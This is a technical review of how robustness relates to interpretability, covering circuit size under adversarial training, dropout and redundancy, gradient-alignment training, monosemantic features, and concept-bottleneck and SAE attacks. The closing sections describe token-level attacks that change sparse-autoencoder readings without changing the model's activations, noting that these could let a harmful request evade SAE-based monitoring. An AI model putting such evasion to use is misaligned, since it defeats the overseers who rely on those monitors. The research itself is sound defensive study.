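To exclude models of this kind, Elimadi accepted a robust model only if its losses under one-step and ten-step attacks differed by at most 0.1. Four of the six qualified, and the main comparison uses the most robust of them. The choice of robustness measure can matter. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) found that, among defended small digit classifiers, those that looked most robust against their own training attack had the least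 stable internal representations.

Elimadi measures robustness by attack susceptibility, which is how much the ten-step attack increases the loss. The increase was 1.642 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) for the standard model and 0.362 for the robust one. This means the attack typically divides the probability of the correct next token by about 5.2 in the standard model and about 1.4 in the robust one. All seven models were right 99.4 to 99.6 percent of the time on the name task, so worse performance does not explain why the robust model looks simpler, at least for this ability.

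### Fewer features for the same task

Elimadi trained three SAEs for each model on the activations entering the eighth of twelve blocks. The average squared error was 2.65 percent lower for the robust model, and the two models' ranges across the three runs did not overlap. After each token's activations were rescaled to the same length, the difference was about 12 percent. This agrees with the ImageNet result, though it comes from a different type of network, with performance matched on one task.

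On the name task, 1,612 SAE entries were active at the relevant positions in the standard model and 1,196 in the robust one, 26 percent fewer. Across the seven models, the number fell steadily as susceptibility fell, from about 1,600 to about 1,180. To account for 90 percent of the total attribution, Elimadi needed 343 entries for the standard model and 276 for the robust one, or 21 and 23 percent of the active entries. The robust model therefore uses fewer features for the task, but its behaviour is concentrated in a similar share of them.

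Elimadi also compared the models without using an SAE, by calculating how the variance of the activations falls from the direction with the most variance to the one with the least. The tenth direction has roughly 8.4 times the variance of the hundredth in the standard model and about 9.7 times in the robust model. The steeper fall in the robust model is consistent with the reconstruction result, which makes it unlikely that the result is only a quirk of SAE training. But it could also explain the result without involving overlap, because activations that vary mostly in a few directions are easier to reconstruct.

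Elimadi also tested whether removing an SAE entry has narrower effects in the robust model, by setting the top 100 entries to zero one at a time and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. The average change on the name task was smaller in the robust model for two pairs of SAEs but larger for the third. So there is good evidence that the robust model uses fewer features for this task, but not that each feature has a more specific role.

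### Circuit size depends on the threshold

Fewer features do not necessarily mean a smaller circuit, because each feature may depend on many components. To find circuits, Elimadi used gradients to estimate how much each connection contributes to preferring the right name, and kept the k connections with the largest estimates, positive or negative. Elimadi tested 16 values of k and recorded the first one that reached each level of faithfulness:

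| Faithfulness required | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi considers a set of connections a circuit only if it reaches at least 85 percent. By that standard, the robust circuit is never larger, and it is four times smaller at 90 percent and eight times smaller at 95 percent. The faithfulness at each size shows where the reversal comes from:

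| Connections kept | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 13% | −9% |
| 256 | 32% | 20% |
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

The standard model leads at low thresholds because its strongest connections account for more of the behaviour. With 512 connections it reaches 73 percent, compared with 61 percent for the robust model. The next 488 connections add only 14 points for the standard model but 30 for the robust one. The standard model then needs another 15,000 connections to gain 11 points. A low threshold measures how much of the behaviour the strongest few hundred connections account for, while a high threshold also measures how many weak connections matter.

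Adversarial training may have shortened this long tail of weak connections, much as it removed the faint traces of other features from the neurons that Allen-Zhu and Li studied. Elimadi did not test this explanation.

The results for the smallest circuits are harder to interpret. With one to four connections, faithfulness was about −97 percent in both models, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name much more strongly than the run with swapped names did. Elimadi suggests this is probably because the ranking ignores the sign of an estimate, so it also selects connections that work against the right answer. The negative name movers described earlier would have this effect. The standard model's early lead may therefore depend partly on the order in which the search adds helpful and harmful connections.

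This lead is also less consistent than the robust model's advantage at high thresholds. Elimadi trained another pair of models on FineWeb, a different collection of web text. In this pair, the robust model needed fewer connections than the standard model at 70 percent (512 against 1,000), 90 percent (1,000 against 4,000) and 95 percent (2,000 against 8,000). In the original set, all four qualifying models also needed fewer connections than the standard model at 90 and 95 percent.

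### Doubts about the size of the difference

The factors of four and eight are uncertain because the tested sizes are far apart. The standard model reaches 90 percent faithfulness between 2,000 and 4,000 connections, and the robust model between 512 and 1,000. If faithfulness rises steadily between the tested sizes, the true ratio is between 2 and about 8 at 90 percent, and between 4 and 16 at 95 percent.

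However, faithfulness does not always rise with the number of connections. The robust model reaches 97 percent with 2,000 connections but falls to 92 percent with 4,000. If we required a circuit to stay above 95 percent at all larger sizes tested, the robust model would need 8,000 connections and the standard model 16,000, a factor of two instead of eight. With 2,000 connections, the standard model misses the 90 percent threshold by one point. The robust model's five-point drop is larger than both this margin and the four-point gap between the two models at 1,000 connections.

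Elimadi ran the circuit search once per model, on 200 prompts, and did not estimate how much the results would change with other prompts. Elimadi also compared all four qualifying robust models with the same standard model, so the four results are not independent. If that standard model had an unusually long tail of weak connections, all four robust models would look better. The FineWeb pair has its own standard model, which makes it the most useful replication, but there is only one such pair.

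The evidence comes from one researcher, one small model and one task on which the models perform equally well. The task with start and end years doesn't provide a second matched comparison, because the robust model is worse at it. Elimadi scores this task by the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones, and the standard model scored 0.671 against the robust model's 0.442. The robust model's smaller circuit at 95 percent (2,000 connections against 8,000) may therefore just reflect its weaker ability. At 90 percent, both models needed 256 connections, whereas the name task showed a large difference at that level.

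Redundancy could also affect the comparison, since a faithful circuit can leave out backup components. Elimadi searched for backups using the conditional co-ablation method of Gong and colleagues. But the sets it produced, of 10 to 14 attention heads and layers, remained far below 85 percent faithfulness in both models, so the experiment does not show whether adversarial training makes a language model more or less redundant.

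The search finds a small circuit, but not necessarily the smallest one. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing the value on each connection, and these estimates are more accurate when the model responds smoothly to changes. Adversarial training tends to make networks smoother, so the search might rank the robust model's connections more accurately and reach high faithfulness with fewer of them, even if the smallest possible circuits in the two models were equally large. A second gradient-based search method gave worse circuits for both models, so it cannot serve as an independent check. Replacing each connection's value in turn and measuring the actual effect would give a ranking that does not depend on gradients. This would require 32,491 interventions in each model, one per connection, which is feasible for a network as small as GPT-2 Small.

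## What dropout does to neurons and features

Dropout is the most direct way to study how redundancy affects interpretability, because a researcher can vary how much damage a network has to tolerate during training by changing only the dropout rate, while keeping the architecture and data the same. The results depend on the rate and on where in the network it applies. In one image classifier, 50 percent dropout left far fewer units with a recognisable meaning, but in some very small networks, even higher rates produced more neurons with a single purpose. Dropout also tends to reduce the number of features a layer represents. It often changes accuracy as well, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of redundancy.

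### How much damage the networks tolerate

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) tested whether dropout makes a network tolerate the loss of units after training. The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST digits at dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent. Some networks learned the true labels, while others had to memorise random ones. The researchers then set a growing number of randomly chosen units to zero and tracked accuracy on the training images.

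All the networks lost little accuracy until the share of missing units reached the dropout rate used in training. Past that point, the networks trained on random labels got worse much faster than those trained on true labels. Morcos and colleagues had predicted this, because a network that memorises can protect each piece of information by copying it to several units, but training does not reward more copies than the dropout rate requires. For example, at least one of three copies nearly always survives when 20 percent of the units are missing, but all three are lost 22 percent of the time when 60 percent are missing.

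The networks trained on true labels were about equally tolerant at all three dropout rates, from 10 to 30 percent. Much of their tolerance probably came from the regularity of the digits, which let the networks represent them without relying on many separate units.

This experiment measured tolerance to component loss, not interpretability. In other networks, Morcos and colleagues also calculated class selectivity, which compares a unit's average activation on its favourite class with its average on all the others:

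$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{others}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{others}}}$$

A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5 on selectivity. Removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others, so the researchers doubted that such units matter much.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy does not show what a single unit does. Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percent and on bedrooms by 15 percent. A network can therefore seem robust to losing a unit because few test images depend on it, even if no other unit can replace it.

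### Units that match a concept

To study whether dropout makes units less readable, researchers needed a way to score many units without asking people about each one. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used photographs in which people had marked the pixels belonging to about 1,200 concepts, such as objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, they took the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent, and compared these regions with each concept:

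$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area in both the unit's regions and the concept}}{\text{area in at least one of them}}$$

They counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if this score exceeded 0.04. That standard is lenient, since 8 shared pixels are enough when the unit's regions and the concept each cover 100 pixels (8/192 = 0.042). The labels were still reasonably good. In the last convolutional layer, human raters found that 71 percent of the automatic labels described the images that activated the unit most strongly, compared with 91 percent of labels written by people. This test included only units that people could interpret.

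Bau and colleagues then trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to recognise places with and without dropout. The standard version uses dropout only in the fully connected layers near the output. Without dropout, the last convolutional layer had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors, and accuracy fell slightly, from 50.0 to 49.2 percent. Dropout in the later layers may therefore have encouraged units in that convolutional layer to represent objects. They trained only one network without dropout, but three repeats of the standard network from different random starting points reached similar levels of interpretability, which is some evidence that the difference was not due to chance.

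When Zhou and colleagues instead applied 50 percent dropout to the last convolutional layer itself, that layer had far fewer interpretable units by the same test. Removing any single unit also did much less harm to the class that depended on it most. The lower count of interpretable units is separate evidence that information about each class had spread out, because the count doesn't involve removing units. The reduced harm alone could just mean that other units were compensating. Units in the preceding layer became more important for individual classes, perhaps to compensate.

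This is the most direct evidence that tolerance to component loss can make neurons harder to interpret, though it comes from one old architecture and one dropout rate. The network with extra dropout was also 2 percent less accurate. Its features may have remained just as easy to separate as directions in activation space. The number of readable units can fall sharply without any change in the features themselves. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 units of a trained layer, which removed no information, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent.

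### Single-purpose neurons at high dropout rates

Higher dropout does not always mean fewer readable neurons. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, trained networks with one hidden layer to sort patterns of 500 bits into ten classes. They counted a neuron as selective if its activations for one class did not overlap at all with its activations for the other nine. This is a much stricter standard than the one in *Network Dissection*, and they could apply it because the dataset was small enough to check every pattern. They trained between 220 and 310 networks at each dropout rate:

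| Dropout rate | 0% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of selective neurons | 18.4 | 16.1 | 20.7 | 34.5 | 73.8 |

The number dipped slightly, then rose steeply. The dip is unlikely to be due to chance, because with so many networks it is about six times its standard error.

Gale and colleagues suggest that neurons with one purpose offer some protection against noise. At a 20 percent dropout rate, a code spread over many neurons loses about 20 percent of its signal every time, while a code in a single neuron is intact 80 percent of the time and missing otherwise. Copies of that neuron can fill in when it is dropped. At 90 percent dropout, the networks averaged about seven selective neurons per class. But all seven would be dropped at once in almost half of the training steps (0.9⁷ = 0.48), so the networks must also have relied on other neurons.

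Most classifiers give each class its own output neuron, but Gale and colleagues trained these networks to produce a pattern over 50 output neurons for each class. When they switched to one output neuron per class, very few selective neurons appeared in the hidden layer. All the inputs in a class also shared a block of ones, which gave a single neuron something reliable to detect. When the researchers disrupted this block enough, the selective neurons disappeared.

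Informal experiments with the toy model of Elhage and colleagues showed a similar change at high dropout rates. Without dropout, features in that model have no tendency to match individual neurons. Dropout removes whole neurons, so it matters which neurons carry each feature. In a version with two hidden neurons and features present in 20 percent of inputs, low dropout rates pushed feature directions away from the neuron axes, so each feature used both neurons. Above about 50 percent, the directions lined up with individual neurons, though in another experiment this happened at 40 percent. The effect was weak or absent when features were common.

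Dropout also reduced superposition in these toy models. With 40 percent dropout, a model with two hidden neurons no longer stored five rare features as a pentagon, and never went beyond antipodal pairs. The dropout model was worse at reconstructing its input, but this doesn't fully explain the reduction, because a model trained without dropout only to the same level of performance still had much more superposition. When features were common and differed in importance, however, dropout slightly increased the overlap.

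Neurons became more readable at dropout rates higher than most people would use. According to Gale and colleagues, typical rates are between 20 and 50 percent, because higher ones slow training. At 20 percent, neurons in both their networks and the toy models were slightly less readable than without dropout. This fits the theoretical argument that moderate noise favours mixing features, though nobody has shown that the dip in readability and the rise at higher rates have the same cause in both experiments.

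### What the activation spectrum reveals

Marshall and Kirchner looked at how a layer's activations vary over many inputs to see whether the layer as a whole had become redundant, which counting readable neurons cannot show. They found the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. These variances, listed from largest to smallest, are the activation spectrum.

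Redundancy makes the spectrum fall more quickly. Suppose three neurons carry three unrelated features, each with variance 1. The spectrum is 1, 1, 1. If the neurons instead carry a, b and a + b, as in the earlier example of an error-correcting code, the spectrum is 3, 1, 0, where the zero means that all the activations lie in a plane.

In real networks, the spectrum often roughly follows a power law, λₖ ∝ k^α, where λₖ is the variance in the k-th direction and α is negative. If α is −1, the 50th direction has a fifth of the variance of the 10th, and if α is −2, it has a twenty-fifth. Marshall and Kirchner trained a network based on ResNet-18 to compress and rebuild CIFAR-10 images at various dropout rates. Higher rates generally made α more negative, concentrating the variance in fewer directions.

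In the later layers, high dropout also made the spectrum more like a step, with similar variances up to a certain point and much smaller ones after it. A linear error-correcting code would produce a sharp step because it spreads variance evenly over some directions and leaves none in the rest. The observed steps were more gradual, so Marshall and Kirchner suspect that the networks had learned a partly nonlinear code, which they did not try to identify.

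A steep spectrum is consistent with redundancy but doesn't prove it. Suppose two of three neurons carry unrelated features with variances of 3 and 1, and the third is always silent. The spectrum is again 3, 1, 0, but losing either active neuron destroys a feature. Removing neurons would distinguish this case from the error-correcting code. The spectrum also stays the same if we rotate the activations, so we can't use it to determine whether individual neurons are monosemantic.

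Another measurement by Marshall and Kirchner suggests that a redundant layer might be easier to read as a whole. They combined all the neurons of a layer with random weights and found that these combinations explained more of the variation in the input as the dropout rate increased. A person might therefore learn more about the input from a few such combinations when the network has been trained with dropout, though the combinations need not correspond to concepts people recognise.

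### More features per neuron, but fewer features in total

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that dropout reduces superposition, though one might expect the opposite from Marshall and Kirchner's argument that moderate dropout encourages polysemantic neurons. The researchers trained small networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on three tasks, each of which was to tell whether a particular set of four bits contained an odd number of ones. They varied the dropout rate from 0 to 90 percent and estimated the number of effective features from how evenly an SAE's activity was spread over its entries. As the dropout rate rose, this number fell steadily, by up to 50 percent.

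The two claims are compatible because one is about how many features each neuron helps represent, and the other is about how many features the layer represents in total. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons represents 100 features, one per neuron. With dropout, it might represent only 50 features, each spread over four neurons, so each neuron would help represent two features on average.

The paper's proposed explanation for the fall is that dropout forces each feature to occupy more neurons, which leaves room for fewer features, so the network drops the less essential ones. Copying a feature should not raise the count, because two neurons that always have the same activation form one direction, and a good SAE needs only one entry to represent it.

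The effect of network width supports this explanation. The number of features fell sharply in narrow networks as the dropout rate rose, while wider networks, which had more room for redundancy, were less sensitive. The toy models also support it, since dropout generally made them use more dimensions per feature.

But the explanation is still a hypothesis. The paper describes the finding as preliminary and does not report how many neurons each feature occupied, a number that should increase if the explanation is correct. Accuracy also fell as the dropout rate rose, so the networks may have had fewer features because they had learned less of the task. A better test would compare networks with equal accuracy and count how many neurons contribute to each SAE direction.

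If the hypothesis is correct, dropout makes a network harder to interpret by studying individual neurons, but could make it easier to interpret by studying features with an SAE, because there would be fewer features to label and less interference between them. The network could also be less capable, since some of the missing features might have been useful.

### Does dropout cause backup heads?

In language models, the main concern about redundancy is self-repair rather than polysemantic neurons. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout had caused the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small, but McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout.

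Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, but it could still make self-repair stronger or more common. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without dropout and compare how well they compensate for the same ablations. Wang and colleagues and McGrath and colleagues studied existing models, which differed in much more than dropout.

There are other possible causes. Rushing and Nanda point to evidence for iterative inference, the idea that each layer slightly improves the model's current prediction. If an early component is missing, later layers receive a worse prediction and have more to correct. They would then compensate even though training never removed any components. Rushing and Nanda present this as speculation.

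Because the tests are narrow, they may also make components look more redundant than they are. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but note that redundancy is more likely within a single task or a small part of the training data. For example, two heads might both copy the right name in sentences about giving something to someone, but behave differently in other text. Both would then be useful to the model, with or without dropout.

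### Language models trained with and without dropout

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained matched language models with dropout rates of 0, 10 and 30 percent, though to study capability and editing rather than self-repair. They used BERT, which fills in missing words, and two sizes of Pythia (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters), which predicts the next word. Each model saw its training text only once, as is usual for large language models, so there was little risk of the overfitting that dropout is meant to prevent.

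The models without dropout predicted text better, and the Pythia models without it were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. After further training on specific tasks, BERT without dropout was better at answering questions about a passage and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout only for the first 35 percent of training also gave worse results than not using it at all.

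Liu and colleagues then tested whether dropout makes it harder to change what a model has learned. They reasoned that if dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, an edit would have to change all of them. They represented each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and shuffled the objects within each relation to create false facts. They then edited BERT models to produce these false facts and checked whether the edits still worked when they rephrased the facts.

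The result depended on the editing method. MEND trains a second network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a change in the model's weights. After enough pretraining, MEND succeeded significantly more often in the model without dropout. ReFT learns to alter the model's activations within a small set of directions, and its success did not differ significantly between the models. Liu and colleagues suggest that ReFT depends less on how far apart the model stores its copies of a fact.

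The better results with MEND are only weak evidence that dropout creates extra copies. The researchers did not look for the copies directly, partly because existing methods for locating facts can give different results for different inputs. The model without dropout was also more capable overall, which might explain why it was easier to edit. Easier editing also may not make a model easier to understand, since MEND changes the weights without showing what they do. A more direct test would be to ablate the same kinds of heads in each Pythia model and measure how much the rest of the model compensates.

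At least in language models, removing dropout seems to improve capability without making the models harder to edit, so developers have little reason to keep it for either purpose. Many have already stopped using it. Liu and colleagues note that early work on dropout used a rate of 50 percent and that BERT and GPT-2 used 10 percent, while no dropout is reported for more recent open models such as LLaMA. Redundancy in models trained without dropout must have other causes, so researchers cannot expect self-repair to disappear just because developers stop using dropout.

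## Networks trained or built to be interpretable

Most experiments so far made a network more robust and then examined how interpretable it had become, but researchers have also tried the reverse. Image classifiers trained to have readable gradients became much harder to attack, and classifiers that used features with a single meaning were more robust to noise. But a readable layer also gives attackers a clear target, and a small change to an input can alter an explanation while hardly affecting the network itself. Weight-sparse transformers, language models designed to have small circuits, are easier to analyze than ordinary transformers, but nobody seems to have measured how robust they are.

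### Training the direction of the gradient

The earliest work of this kind controlled the length of the input gradient rather than its direction. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised large gradients during training. A network with small gradients responds weakly to small changes in its input, so the penalty's protection against attacks is expected and does not show whether readability contributed. Noack, Ahern and colleagues later trained networks to have interpretable gradients and found that these networks were also more robust.

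Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tried to isolate readability by training only the direction of the gradient. For an image x with label y, they minimised

$$L(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{t}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla f_t(x),\,g_t(x)\big)\Big)$$

where L is the usual classification loss, f_t is the network's score for class t, and g_t(x) is a target direction that should make x look more like class t. The cosine is 1 when the gradient points in the target direction, whatever its length, and λ sets how much this matters. The network never sees an attacked image during training.

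Nobody knows the correct target directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried several. The simplest pointed from x towards one arbitrary training image of each class. The most elaborate used a diffusion model. For the class "horse", for example, they calculated the direction that makes x a more probable image of a horse and subtracted the direction that makes it a more probable image of any kind, leaving the change that makes it more horse-like.

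They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes the gradient-free Square Attack. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Ordinary images | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
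| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Training for readable gradients gave the network substantial robustness, but ℓ∞ adversarial training did better in all three columns. The gradient method did better in settings where adversarial training is known to struggle. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, it reached 66.0 percent under ℓ2 attack, compared with 46.3 percent for the better of the two adversarially trained networks, and it was about 20 points more accurate on ordinary images. Its advantage was similar for a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 (61.0 against 43.0 percent). On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the two methods were about equal under ℓ2 attack.

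The gradient method was also more robust than adversarial training to larger attacks. When Ganz and colleagues raised the ℓ2 limit from the 0.5 used in adversarial training to 1, the network trained with the gradient method had an accuracy of 30.4 percent, compared with 18.8 percent for the adversarially trained network. Adversarial training with the larger limit would probably have closed this gap, while lowering accuracy on ordinary images. Adding the gradient term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised accuracy under ℓ2 attack from 57.4 to 62.7 percent and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary images.

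### Whether smoothness explains the gain

The objective does not reward short gradients. Multiplying all the class scores by ten would make every gradient ten times as long without changing the cosines, the predictions or the distance to the decision boundary. Robustness depends on the length of the gradient relative to the margin between the scores, and training the gradient's direction can reduce this ratio indirectly.

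A toy experiment by Ganz and colleagues suggests how aligned gradients can make a network robust. They placed alternating groups of training points from two classes along a straight line in a plane. Standard training and training for aligned gradients both gave perfect accuracy on ordinary test points, but under attack the standard network's accuracy fell to 0 percent and the other's to 75.5 percent. To tell the classes apart, a network needs some sensitivity along the line, but none at right angles to it. Suppose the standard network's gradient has length 1 along the line and length 10 at right angles. Its total length is about 10, so an attacker who leaves the line needs only about a tenth of the change needed along it. Aligning the gradient with the line removes the component at right angles, which makes the gradient more meaningful and about ten times shorter. In this case, alignment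 produces robustness by making the network smoother, so alignment and smoothness are not rival explanations.

In real images, though, the targets may produce smoothness for a reason unrelated to readability. The direction from x towards a fixed image changes slowly as x changes. If the gradient of each class score were exactly this direction, the difference between two class scores would be a linear function of the image, which is about as smooth as a classifier can be. The results under ℓ2 attack fit this explanation fairly well, since pointing the gradients towards one arbitrary image per class gave 46.6 percent accuracy, most of what the diffusion model achieved. Under ℓ∞ attack, the better targets nearly doubled accuracy, so their quality also matters.

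With the diffusion targets, some of the robustness may have come from the noise used to make them. The targets describe how an ideal classifier would respond to images with noise added, and Ganz and colleagues chose a medium amount of noise because the targets looked meaningless at low noise levels. Randomized smoothing shows that averaging a classifier over noisy images makes it robust even if nobody trains its gradients.

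Ganz and colleagues also found that raising λ made the gradients look more readable and the network more robust. This does not separate the explanations either, since a higher λ would also push the network harder towards the smooth targets. A better control would use targets that are equally smooth but meaningless to people, such as a scrambled image for each class, and compare networks with the same ordinary accuracy. Ganz and colleagues write that methods that only shorten the gradient do not make it readable, but Srinivas and colleagues got readable gradients by moderately penalizing length. Short gradients and readable gradients seem to appear together whichever one researchers train for, so it is hard to say which causes the robustness.

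### Features with a single meaning

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, made the features inside a network more monosemantic and tested several kinds of robustness, though not resistance to adversarial attacks. They trained a ResNet-18 on unlabelled images with contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same picture and different activations to different pictures. To make the features more monosemantic, one method allowed only activations of zero or more during this training, so that each neuron tended to respond to images of a single class. The other left the network unchanged and replaced its activations with the entries of an SAE.

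To compare the features, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each set while giving some of the training images a random wrong label. These are the accuracies on a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes:

| Features | Correct labels | 50% wrong labels | 90% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 56.4% | 34.4% |
| SAE | 66.2% | 59.7% | 45.9% |
| Non-negative | 66.7% | 62.3% | 48.1% |

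With correct labels, the more readable features were almost as accurate as the others among the three sets. The advantage grew to 13.7 points when 90 percent of the labels were wrong. A classifier can still learn from such data because the right label remains about eleven times as common as any particular wrong one. On CIFAR-100, the largest gain was 9.2 points, but the non-negative features were 1.7 points worse with correct labels.

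The monosemantic features also did better when Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the test images or replaced photographs with sketches and stylised pictures. The advantage grew as the noise got stronger. When they retrained the whole network with only 10 percent of the labelled images, the non-negative version was 3.9 points more accurate on new images, although it fitted the training images less well.

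The lower training accuracy suggests that these features may help by making it harder to memorise mistakes in the data. Many ways of restricting a classifier have that effect, so a fair control would train a more restricted classifier on the ordinary features. The measure of monosemanticity also makes this result more likely. Zhang and colleagues score a neuron by the share of the images activating it that belong to its most common class. A neuron with a high score is almost a detector for that class, so the classifier only has to match neurons to labels. Neurons that respond to single concepts unrelated to the classes, such as "striped", might not help as much.

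The evidence from language models is more mixed. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's training to avoid harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 that had this training, using both a common method, which learns small additions to the weights, and a variant that sets negative values inside those additions to zero. After fine-tuning on movie reviews, the average harmfulness score was 7.90 with the common method and 3.53 with the variant. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the scores were nearly equal (6.12 and 6.04). The researchers measured how many values were zero in these models, but not whether each remaining value had a single meaning.

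Their theoretical argument is weaker than the image experiments. It considers two features, x₁ and x₂, and a label for whether x₁ is larger. A monosemantic neuron stores x₁, while a polysemantic one stores x₁ − x₂. Zhang and colleagues prove that as label noise increases, a measure of class separation falls faster for the polysemantic neuron, and is lower than the monosemantic neuron's from 25 percent noise onwards. But the sign of x₁ − x₂ determines the label, so the polysemantic neuron separates the classes perfectly, which x₁ alone cannot do. The measure divides the distance between the class means by the product of the two standard deviations, so halving all of a neuron's activations doubles its score. If we divide by the square root of that product instead, scale no longer matters, and the polysemantic neuron still scores higher at 40 percent noise (0.33 against 0.25).

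### A readable layer as a target

A concept bottleneck model has interpretability built into its structure. It first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "curved beak" or "striped wing", and then predicts the class from these concepts alone. A person can check the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong.

In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026) argues that the concept layer also gives attackers a new target. By changing the value of a concept such as beak shape, an attacker could make the model classify a hawk as a crane. The explanation would then support the wrong answer, so a person checking the explanation might not notice anything wrong. In a medical model, an attacker might suppress "irregular border" so that the model classifies a malignant skin lesion as benign.

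The smallest change that works is easy to calculate if the class scores are a linear function of the concepts, as they often are. To move from class A to class B, it is

$$\lVert\delta\rVert=\frac{s_A-s_B}{\lVert w_A-w_B\rVert}$$

where s_A and s_B are the two scores and w_A and w_B the weights that turn concepts into scores. Sridhar applied this to a model that recognises 15 species of bird from 312 concepts, and found that small changes to the concept values were enough.

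The same formula holds for the last layer of almost any classifier, so it does not show that naming the concepts makes a network easier to attack. The calculation also starts from the concept layer, while an outside attacker would have to change the concepts by changing pixels. If the concept values can change at most L times as much as the pixels do, a change of 0.46 in the concepts needs a change of at least 0.46/L in the pixels, which is a weak guarantee when L is large. Researchers would need to compare pixel attacks on the bottleneck network and an ordinary network of the same size to find out whether the bottleneck itself makes a network easier to attack.

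Sridhar also proposes a defence, a training penalty that reportedly raised the average change needed for an attack from 0.46 to over 4,200. The second figure cannot be a distance between valid sets of concept values, because each of the 312 values lies between 0 and 1, and two such sets are at most about 17.7 apart (the square root of 312). No attack on a working classifier would need a larger change than that.

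### Fragile networks and fragile explanations

In a concept bottleneck model, the prediction depends on the concepts that a person reads, so changing them changes the answer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is usually separate from the network it describes, and the network runs the same way without it, so an attacker may be able to change the SAE's description without changing the network's behaviour. A network is fragile if small changes to the input greatly alter its activations or output, while an explanation is fragile if it changes much more than the network does. A faithful explanation has to change when the network's computation changes, so an unstable explanation may accurately describe an unstable network.

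*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found clear evidence that explanations from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be fragile. The attacks, tested on SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 language models, replaced one token of a short text or added one at the end, using gradients to search for the most effective token. Some tried to make the SAE entries for one text resemble those for an unrelated text, while others tried to switch a particular entry on or off. In most settings, the attacks changed the SAE entries without notably affecting the model's activations. In one example, replacing one token doubled the overlap between the active entries for two unrelated texts.

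One reason may be that an SAE separates active entries from inactive ones with a cutoff. Some SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest entries. If the weakest entry kept has a strength of 1.00 and the next one 0.99, a change of 0.02 is enough to swap them. An attacker who finds a direction that swaps many such pairs can replace much of the list while hardly moving the activations. Someone could therefore evade monitoring by writing a harmful request that the SAE labels as harmless while the model processes it as before.

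Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested rewordings that an ordinary user might make by accident. They studied SAEs, which reconstruct a layer's activations, and transcoders, which imitate its computation, for five families of language models. They replaced one word with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. Averaged over layers, the overlap was equivalent to about 11 of the 20 features staying the same for GPT-2's SAE, and between 17 and 18 for Gemma 2 2B's. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to about 5 features for GPT-2 and 14 for Gemma.

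These tests only find examples of instability, so the worst case may be worse. Ladner and Althoff therefore also tried to prove limits. For a set 𝓗 that contains the activations of all the reworded inputs, they looked for the smallest δ such that

$$\lVert h-\mathrm{SAE}(h)\rVert_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{for every }h\in\mathcal H$$

This means no value in the SAE's reconstruction is ever off by more than δ. The error an attack produces is a lower limit on δ. An upper limit comes from a verifier, a program that checks mathematically what a network can do on a whole set of inputs. For GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the verifier's weakness alone does not explain the growing error there.

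Retraining GPT-2's SAE at one layer with this goal in mind lowered the proven upper limit by about 90 percent. The SAE also used 81 percent fewer active features, about 14 on average, so greater stability and shorter explanations can go together. Even with the improved SAEs, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee survival under rewording for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features. More may survive, because the set 𝓗 includes activations that no actual sentence produces. The guarantees also cover only one layer at a time.

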